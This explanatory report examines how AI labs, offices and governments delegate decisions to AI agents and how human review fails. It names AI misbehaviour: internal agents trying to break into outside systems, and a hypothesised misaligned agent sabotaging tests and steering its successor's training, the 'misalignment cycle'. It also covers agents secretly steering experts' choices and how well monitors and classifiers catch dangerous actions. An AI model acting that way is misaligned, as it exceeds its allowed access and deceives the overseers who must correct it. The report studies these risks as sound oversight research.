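But the value of the human check depends almost entirely on the filters. If 1,000 transcripts in one week contained serious misconduct and the filters couldn't tell them from the rest, the chance that the 50 transcripts people read would include any of them would be between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic hasn't extensively evaluated its summaries or the human review that follows them, and that nobody has published a test of whether the human reviewers catch what the monitors miss.

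At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions went to a person. This is a higher share than at Anthropic, but the companies may measure agents' activity in units of different sizes, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI supervises its agents more closely.

### Which decisions remain with people?

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also said that people still choose what to research, assess the ideas and results, and decide whether to scale, pause or release systems. HotHardware gives a similar account of Anthropic, where Claude can run a clearly specified experiment but choosing which problems are worth solving remains a human strength.

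Pistillo and colleagues agree that companies have delegated decision-making less than any other function. They divide it into setting the direction of research and authorising consequential steps, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model. Their main example of a shift is an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful role left to a person was setting the direction. That person still made the most important decision, but no longer made the smaller choices that might have revealed that the direction was wrong.

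The rise from under 1% to 26% isn't enough to support the claim in the report's summary that companies are increasingly handing over decisions on safety and deployment. When AI "leads" a task, people still supervise the work and approve the output, and the 26% doesn't show which decisions were involved. The body of the report also states that consequential decisions to proceed or stop remain under human control.

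The evidence for a loss of real authority is stronger than for a loss of formal authority. Agents generate data and environments for testing new models, and summarise and analyse the results. An executive deciding whether to release a model may therefore depend on an AI's account of how another AI behaved. The executive can refuse to release it, but may have no independent basis for doing so.

Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028. But OpenAI's stated goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, which wouldn't be a complete handoff by Apollo's definition. The goal leaves open whether that supervision would be effective.

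### Does the delegated work speed up research?

The most thorough outside investigation suggests that delegating work to agents has had a real effect, which would be unlikely if they were mostly producing code that nobody needed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

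*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings: faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that research has accelerated, but can't check by how much.

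Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, the company had said only that it might cross it soon.

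In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models that existed in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

None of this measures who makes the decisions. A laboratory could double its pace with people still in charge if agents finished in an afternoon the experiments those people had planned for the week. Faster research matters for control mainly because it leaves less time to catch a mistake in one model before the next model arrives.

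### Why Apollo sees a risk of losing control

Pistillo and colleagues are concerned with loss of control through misaligned agents, the active route to a takeover. Companies can't guarantee that their agents are aligned, and tests are becoming less reliable because models are getting better at recognising them. A company that keeps delegating its research may therefore unknowingly give some of it to a misaligned agent. That agent could influence the training of the next model or sabotage the tests meant to reveal its faults. If the next model is also misaligned, and more capable, it can do the same more effectively. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

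This delegation also weakens people's ability to stop it. They see agents' activity only after AI systems have filtered it, there is too much of it to read, and as agents take on more abstract tasks, people may no longer understand which goals the agents are pursuing. Anthropic describes a related danger in its scenario where AI fully automates its own development. According to The Decoder, the company worries that occasional alignment failures could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control.

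The handoff affects two of the three parts of the earlier takeover risk calculation. By giving agents access to the training and testing of future models, it raises the chance that a misaligned agent could act effectively and the chance that people would fail to stop it. It doesn't make today's agents more likely to be misaligned. To assess that likelihood, Pistillo and colleagues rely on other evidence, including incidents in 2026 in which companies' internal agents tried to break into outside systems.

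The calculation leaves out the cycle, in which misalignment in one model could make misalignment more likely in the next. This is the most worrying and least tested part of the argument. A misaligned agent would have to influence its successor in the way it intends without monitors or staff noticing. Aligned agents could also make misalignment less likely by helping to find faults in new models, which is one reason OpenAI gives for automating research. But the cycle doesn't have to be likely to be a concern, and a company that can't tell a misaligned agent from an aligned one has little basis for putting the cycle's probability near zero.

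Apollo tests monitoring systems for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has an interest in both the problem its report describes and the solution it recommends, which is for independent assessors to examine what companies disclose. But its figures on how little people review come from the companies themselves, which have no obvious reason to understate their supervision.

### What this means for gradual disempowerment

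Apollo's argument depends on agents being misaligned, but delegation could also reduce people's influence even if every agent did as it was told. As in the invoice example, agents take over the routine work and then the checking, until people are approving proposals they have few ways to assess. AI companies have clearly handed over the routine work and much of the checking. They are the best available evidence that capable, well-resourced organisations will delegate this much when the agents are good enough.

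AI companies are poor evidence of how fast other organizations will delegate work to agents. Claude writes over 90% of the code added at Anthropic, while Claude Code makes 4.5% of public commits on GitHub. These measures aren't equivalent, but the gap is wide enough to show that AI companies aren't typical even of software development. Their staff know the agents unusually well and can use models that nobody else has. Software is unusual too, because programmers can often test a result within seconds and restore the previous version if it fails, while courts and hospitals can seldom do either.

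Most people have some say over the economy and the state, but they had none over AI research even before agents took it on. The people who directly lose influence as agents take over are therefore the AI companies' own researchers and engineers, a small group that has been a check on the companies' leaders. An engineer can object to a dangerous project, refuse to work on it or resign, and a company that needs thousands of engineers has to take notice, while one that needs a few dozen people and 30,000 obedient agents has much less reason to. If the agents are aligned with whoever gives the orders, handing research over to them seems more likely to concentrate power than to leave nobody in charge.

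OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, and it reached that goal on time. Someone who already believed the company's plan learned little from this, but someone who expected ordinary business obstacles to delay it by years has a reason to consider slow adoption less likely, at least in organisations that build their own agents.

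## What decisions have offices and public administrations handed to AI?

Offices have handed AI a lot of drafting and sorting, and some power to decide routine cases. In the best-documented public example, a trial in the US Medicare programme, AI may approve a treatment by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. There is no reliable count of how many administrative decisions AI makes, in government or in private offices.

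Administrative work matters to the argument about disempowerment because officials apply rules with discretion. Suppose a tenant loses a housing benefit for missing an appointment. A clerk can ask why, learn that the tenant was in hospital, and restore the payment. Kulveit and colleagues say this kind of discretion helps tie a state to the people it governs, because citizens can question officials and hold them to account. If the clerk refuses, the tenant can appeal, and someone else has to review the case. Appeals give influence to people with no money and little political power, as long as the appeal body is independent and the agency obeys it.

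Discretion also lets clerks favour their friends or punish people they dislike, and software that treats similar cases alike could be fairer. The danger in replacing clerks' judgement is that nobody will be left who can make an exception when a rule gives an absurd result.

### Drafting, sorting, recommending and deciding

An AI system in a benefits office could draft the letter after a clerk has decided a case, sort applications by how suspicious they look, recommend that the clerk grant or refuse each one, or decide cases itself.

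Sorting cases can affect people more than it seems to. If the software flags a family for investigation, the family may wait months for money that everyone else receives within a week, even though the software has refused nobody. A recommendation can also become a decision in practice if the clerk is rushed, as in the invoice example, though it takes experiments to measure how well reviewers resist bad recommendations.

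The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided who got a loan. The court looked at real as well as formal authority, and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. EU data protection law restricts such decisions and, where it allows them, generally lets people ask for human intervention and contest the result.

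### Clerical work in private offices

Most of the office work visible in conversations with Claude is drafting. In its June 2026 usage report, Anthropic found that 20% of work conversations produced documents or reports, 7% draft emails, and 6% analyses or summaries. The user normally sees these drafts before anyone else does.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that office and administrative tasks were more common when businesses built Claude into their own software than in chat. These businesses were also more likely to hand over whole tasks. A program that sorts incoming invoices overnight, for example, may run without anyone reading its output. But the report's task categories describe only the kind of work, so they can't show whether Claude summarised an insurance claim or rejected it.

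The choice of tool affects how much people delegate. The median chat that produced an article or blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human instruction. Across all kinds of output, about two thirds of the difference in Claude's autonomy between chat and Claude Code came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. Some of the difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. An office could therefore delegate much more by moving its staff from a chatbot to an agent, even if it took on no new kind of work.

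*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that as agents spread through the company, sales staff closed more deals each and the company processed more contracts. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so they built tools to monitor the agents, much as the company's engineers had done. Few offices use AI this heavily, but in any that did, reading all the agents' output would take a similar share of employees' time.

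Clerical jobs can disappear without layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. As Anthropic customers, these companies don't represent businesses in general. Still, the Census Bureau's finding that AI had led to job cuts in only 2% of firms could miss departments that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave.

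The available figures on AI use in insurance are very broad. A 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 US states found that 92% used AI or machine learning, planned to, or planned to explore it, so the figure could include insurers that weren't yet using either. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes a dispute over how insurers that run private Medicare plans use AI. Some of these insurers say it helps clinicians decide which treatments to cover, while patient advocates argue that AI alone has made some of the decisions. Without the insurers' records, outsiders can't tell how often either happens.

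Hiring has the same problem on a larger scale. Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, is defending a US lawsuit that alleges its tools discriminate by age. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period at issue. That number includes both rejections by recruiters who had read the application and rejections that followed from an automatic filter, so the software may have decided far fewer.

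### What government inventories count

The US government publishes the longest list of public-sector uses of AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611 across 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. But ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at roughly 2,133, which would make the increase about 69%.

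On either estimate, the increase exaggerates how fast officials are handing over work. NASA alone listed 425 uses, a rise of about 2,260% according to FedScoop, which implies that it listed only about 18 the year before. NASA accounts for more than a fifth of the government's increase, even on the larger estimate. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted about half of the uses (1,818 of 3,611).

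The inventory also omits some uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office, lets agencies certify that they use common commercial AI products without listing every use. An official's use of an ordinary chatbot to draft letters might therefore never appear in the inventory.

Agencies do have to list each "high-impact" use individually. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety, so these are the uses where AI comes closest to recommending and deciding. Agencies had to put minimum safeguards in place for them by April 2026, including human oversight and a way for people to appeal. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that some parts of the Justice Department hadn't finished the required assessments.

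Even a complete inventory would not show how many decisions AI makes, because a tool that summarises documents for ten lawyers and one that screens a million applications would each count as one entry.

The UK's records are better designed for this purpose. Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The form has fields for how often officials use the tool, who reviews its output and how people can appeal. But a parliamentary committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 public bodies, 37% already used AI. Many records are probably missing, so adding up the entries would not give a national total.

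### Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, has rarely made doctors ask for approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year trial of such "prior authorisation" in six states. The trial, known as WISeR, covers 13 services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI.

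Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), a doctor sends the company a request and the patient's records. AI may approve the request with no human involvement, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review any refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor can also treat the patient without sending a request, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

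This asymmetry makes sense for the patient, since a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval. But it makes the human safeguard depend entirely on how carefully clinicians review refusals.

Other contractors still formally approve or deny the claims. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) that these contractors must follow the reviewing company's decision. It concluded that the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the reviewing companies. Real authority therefore moved from one set of companies to another, while formal authority stayed where it was. GAO's finding doesn't show how much of the real authority then passed to the software.

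The reviewing companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, so they gain when they refuse a request. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also cuts their pay if they score poorly on quality, but only by 5% to 10%, according to documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*).

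According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a formal appeal is available only after the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim. To appeal, the patient therefore has to go ahead with a treatment that the reviewer has already refused to approve, and may have to pay for it if the appeal fails. People who can't afford that risk never appear in the appeal statistics, so a small number of successful appeals wouldn't show that the refusals were right.

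EFF reports that in the first three months, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies were supposed to reply within three. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

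Patients also received less of the treatment. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared health records from the six states with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the trial states received steroid injections 15% less often than expected, and the other services nearly 20% less often. The gap narrowed in the second half of that period. The researchers don't yet know whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary.

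They also can't attribute the fall to AI. An earlier Medicare requirement for approval of certain outpatient procedures helped reduce spending on them from $51 million to $35 million per half-year between 2019 and 2023, without WISeR's companies. Requiring doctors to ask permission reduces treatment, whoever reviews the request. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know how often it recommended refusal and how often the clinician disagreed. CMS's examples of the data it might collect include the number of refusals that companies later reverse, but not how often clinicians disagree with the AI. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that each company uses its own proprietary algorithm, and that CMS and one of the companies declined to give details of how that company's algorithm works.

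Some of the worst early failures involved very little AI. Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. The company responsible for Arizona had sent no decision letters by late February, and patients can't contest a decision they haven't received. Hanson reports that within the first three months CMS demanded explanations from four of the six companies and threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer.

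Congress can still end the trial. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. Congress will have another chance when the current spending law expires on 11 December 2026. The stakes are fairly low for now, since KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicted only a modest effect in the first year. But in a planning document, CMS considered adding cancer treatment and air ambulances, for which a wait of several weeks could be fatal.

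### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused far more harm with much simpler technology. From 2015 the government used it to find welfare recipients it had overpaid. Its central method, income averaging, consisted of dividing one number by another.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from a job in the first half of a year, then lost it and claimed benefits for the second half. The tax office's records showed only the annual total. The system divided that total by the 26 fortnights in a year and got A$1,000 for each. The student had correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system treated A$1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income and calculated a debt.

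Before Robodebt, a compliance officer usually checked such a mismatch with the employer. The scheme left that work to the welfare recipient, who had to find payslips that could be several years old. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find them, the government kept the averaged figure. Without the manual check, the government could start as many as 20,000 cases a week, up from about 20,000 a year.

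Internal review failed first, when the proposal that went to ministers left out government lawyers' 2014 warning that averaging wasn't consistent with the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated in 2017 but relied partly on misleading information from the departments involved.

Appeals worked for the people who made them. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted each ruling for that case alone and kept sending debt notices to other people. It didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which would have published its decision, so in effect the government could keep losing cases without having to change the system.

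Legal aid lawyers then went to the Federal Court. The department cancelled the first client's debt, which left the court with little to rule on. In November 2019 the department conceded a second case, and the court declared that debt invalid. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month and later agreed to refund the money. A judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Labor promised a royal commission, won the 2022 election and set one up. The commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The election helped establish who was responsible, but the court case had ended the practice two and a half years earlier.

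### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used software to select childcare benefit applications for officials to review, but people made the worst decisions. The authority paid the benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to them. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for risk, and it sent those with the highest scores to an official. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The official couldn't see why an application had scored highly, and so had little basis for deciding that the score was wrong.

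Separately, investigators who suspected a childminding agency of fraud stopped payments to hundreds of its customers at once. Parents who had missed a signature or a small contribution had to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority also denied many of them an affordable repayment plan because it had labelled them fraudsters.

Parents could object and go to court, but this barely helped. The authority took far longer than the law allowed to answer objections, and it withheld documents from parents and judges. For years, the highest administrative court accepted the authority's harsh, all-or-nothing reading of the law, so appealing to an independent human judge did not protect parents from it.

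An internal legal adviser and the national ombudsman warned in 2017 that the authority had treated parents wrongly. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept investigating, and in October 2019 the court reversed its position. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry found that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The prime minister's party again won the most seats in the March 2021 election, and he stayed in office. Many parents waited years for compensation.

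### Did these governments lose control?

These governments did not lose control of their systems, which would have meant that the people in charge tried to change them and failed. Australian ministers wanted the savings, and once the government decided to stop relying on averaging, it did so almost immediately. Dutch officials and judges chose a strict reading of the law and could choose another. The welfare recipients and the parents did lose influence, but they lost it to other people.

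Correction came late, but courts and parliaments were able to stop the harm and order repayment, which is what matters most for whether disempowerment becomes permanent. Internal review and individual appeals, which people are supposed to use first, failed for years in both countries. The harm stopped because a few outsiders had the time, skill and independence to look for a pattern across thousands of cases.

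Those outsiders also had advantages that heavier use of AI might take away. A lawyer could explain income averaging to a judge in two sentences, but a model that weighs hundreds of factors might be impossible to explain. Officials who objected left memos, which investigators later used to show what the departments had known. An agency that had replaced those officials with obedient AI agents might have no such record. But AI could also make patterns easier to find. A legal aid office able to compare every tribunal ruling in 2017 might have exposed Robodebt two years sooner.

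The victims in both countries were a minority, and most of the people who defended them didn't depend on the benefits. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which most people have as little economic leverage as welfare recipients do now. That would leave fewer people outside the system with the power to help those in it.

Both cases became famous because somebody uncovered them, and similar schemes that nobody challenged would be missing from the record, so we can't use these two to estimate how often this kind of failure is corrected. They do show that human review can fail badly without any advanced AI, even in countries that later repair the damage. The earlier illustrative calculation used 0.1 as the probability of failing review if delegation is correctable. These cases are a reason to raise that number, though two aren't enough to determine by how much.

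## When a person signs off, does the person still decide?

A person who must approve an AI agent's proposals can refuse them, but in recent experiments people mostly chose what the agent favoured and missed most of the dangerous actions that researchers had planted. Real authority can therefore pass to the agent even when a person formally approves every decision.

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person signing off. In Medicare's trial a clinician must review every refusal, and the leading AI companies say people still decide which models to release. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such an approval may not be a human decision. They cite a trial in which researchers secretly told people's agents to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

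### A coin flip that settled the analysis

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) recruited 50 analysts for that trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. All were trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. The analysts used Claude Code to work out whether an advisory service had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive. The board wanted to extend the service if productivity had risen by about 3% to 4%, and to end it otherwise.

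On the way, each analyst had to make four choices:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop per hectare | Crop per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining the service | Direct comparison, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |

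Experts could defend either option in each choice, but a single choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The study therefore compares analysts whose agent favoured one option with analysts whose agent favoured the other. If the agent had no influence, the analysts would have chosen the option the coin picked half the time.

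People chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. So they picked a given option in 86% of cases when the agent favoured it and in 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Roughly 72% of the choices, or more, would have been different if the coin flip had made the agent favour the other option.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) gives more detail on how this happened. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with a position analysts had already taken, 60% switched. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They remembered most of what they had decided,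 and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Both options were defensible, so none of this shows that the analysts made mistakes. They were also new to farming, and some may have been happy to let the agent settle questions they didn't care about. The trial had no human adviser for comparison, so a colleague who spoke first might have had as much influence as the agent.

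But colleagues differ from one another, while thousands of teams may use the same model. When the researchers gave the agent no side to argue for, it picked the same combination of options in 91% of runs. Ten teams could each sign their own report and appear to confirm one another's findings, when they had all accepted the same model's choices.

The trial is weaker evidence for the decisions that most concern Pistillo and colleagues, such as whether to release a model. The closest equivalent was the final recommendation to extend or end the service, where the agent also had a randomly chosen preference. The effect was only 17 percentage points and wasn't statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of these recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it needs repeating. If it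 holds up, an executive could ignore an agent's advice on whether to release a model and still reach the agent's answer, because the agent had chosen the measurements.

Working with the agent may also have improved the reports. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the work took a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. But only 11 people worked without AI, and 新智元 (2026) reports that they had chosen to do so, so they may already have differed from the others. An analyst with an agent could still plausibly write a sounder report and have less say over its conclusions.

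### What a 97% approval rate means

The analysts faced a handful of difficult choices in an hour, while a programmer who approves each of an agent's actions faces dozens or hundreds of easy ones. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cited a figure of 93%.

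The person may well still decide, but we can't tell from the approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are harmful.

| Reviewer | Share approved | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the harmful requests | 98% | 20 |
| Rejects 20 requests at random | 98% | 0.4 on average |
| Rejects the harmful requests and 80 harmless ones | 90% | 20 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |

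The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate, but the random one has about a one-in-three chance of stopping even one harmful request. The approval rate would also rise if the agent improved and nobody changed their habits.

Changes in approval rates over time are also hard to interpret. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a 2026 analysis of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As people gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. They may have stopped reading closely, but they may also have learned to give the agents clearer tasks, which would lead to better code that needs fewer comments.

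Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole task. Users evidently don't approve everything they are shown, and they seem to save their attention for deciding what the agent should do. This fits the earlier finding that users make most of the planning decisions, though the rejection rate doesn't show whether they reject the right plans.

### How many planted errors do people catch?

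Researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, which the approval rate does not measure. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands. Anthropic's classifier, an AI system that decides in "auto mode" which actions can run without the user's approval, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it would have allowed.

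The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. But they also had little to lose, and a programmer might read a command more closely if it could delete her own company's customer records. Anthropic was also arguing for making auto mode the default, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the test, which matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. These are reasons not to apply the 13.6% to programmers in general, but they would have to distort the result enormously for ordinary click-by-click approval to be a good safeguard.

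Anthropic's data from real work suggest the same, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs.

People can miss bad advice as easily as a bad command. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options for everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers designed one option to be best. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse one shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20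 in emotional ones.

In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser, so satisfaction would have been a poor warning sign. The experiment is also relevant to takeover, because a misaligned agent that needed a person's permission might get it by giving friendly, plausible advice.

### Why reviewers defer

Reviewing many requests wears people down. In Anthropic's test, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop may partly reflect differences between the people tested early and those who reached the fiftieth request, who were perhaps the ones who clicked fastest. But the decline fits much older research. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes Norman Mackworth's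 experiments of the late 1940s, in which people watching for rare signals became much worse at spotting them within half an hour.

Employers add pressure to review quickly. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that its internal Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person. A manager can see that delay but might never learn about an error that a slower review would have caught. Once companies remove the delay, agents do far more between checks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

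Reviewers with plenty of time can still show automation bias, a tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to stop looking when it raises no alarm. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people using an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for people without the aid.

Even skilled people can make worse judgments when a computer assists them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six people are too few to support a general rule, and today's tools are different. But the finding is a reason not to assume that human review is an effective safeguard just because the reviewer is an expert.

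The way an AI system presents a case can also decide the outcome. Park points out that AI condenses long documents before a manager sees them. Suppose a housing officer reads a one-page summary of a tenant's 60-page file. Every sentence in the summary may be true, but it leaves out the tenant's stay in hospital. The officer can overrule the AI, but she has no reason to, because she never learns the fact that would change her mind. In the farm trial, the agent likewise rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

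The officer's employer may not have chosen the slant either, so a manager may be accountable for a judgement that nobody in the organisation made. Vendors train priorities into commercial AI models, and a customer's instructions can shift these only so far. Park compared versions of one model from before and after this training and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances justified a change.

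Fear of blame probably makes deference worse, though the evidence for this is thinner. A doctor who overrules the system and is wrong has to defend the decision alone, while one who followed it can point to the system. If a hospital investigates every override and no approvals, its doctors will learn to approve. But people who expect punishment for letting harm through may reject too much. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in 2022 and concluded that such oversight mainly makes procedures look sound and shifts blame onto the person who signed off. None of the experiments described here varied who would take the blame, so they can't show how much it matters.

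Finally, people who leave the work to AI may lose the understanding they need to check it. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI assistance finished only slightly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz about the concepts they had just used, compared with 67% for those without it. The trial tested people learning something new, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers forget what they already know.

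Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is self-reinforcing. Developers tell users to check an agent's output but give them few tools to do it, and long use then erodes the skills that checking requires.

### Can experts and automated checks do better?

Someone who approves fewer actions may be supervising better. An editor who reads a finished chapter has more influence on the book than one who must approve every sentence as the author types it. Experienced Claude Code users turn off approvals more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be doing something similar.

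*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) provides some direct evidence of skilled supervision. Twenty professionals with varying experience of data science took the same hiring test with the same agent, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more got through more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less of the test, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work.

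The study is small, but the trade-off it describes matters well beyond data science. An employer that counts finished tasks would rate the careful experts as its slowest workers.

In the trial with the farms, by contrast, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The two results are also compatible, because experts can recognize an invalid solution and so have grounds to reject it. When both options are valid, their expertise gives them less reason to resist the agent's recommendation.

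Automated checks have a similar limit. Auto mode's classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. On the evidence so far, it does this better than a tired person. Apollo Research also tested it with artificial attacks designed to fool it, and it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. People who no longer have to approve every command could spend that time on the agent's plans instead.

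But the classifier doesn't assess whether a farm board should care about crops per hectare or crops per unit of cost. KIberblick notes that checking only for errors wouldn't reveal the agent's influence in that trial, because neither option was an error. So companies could have fewer accidents without giving people any more say over the result.

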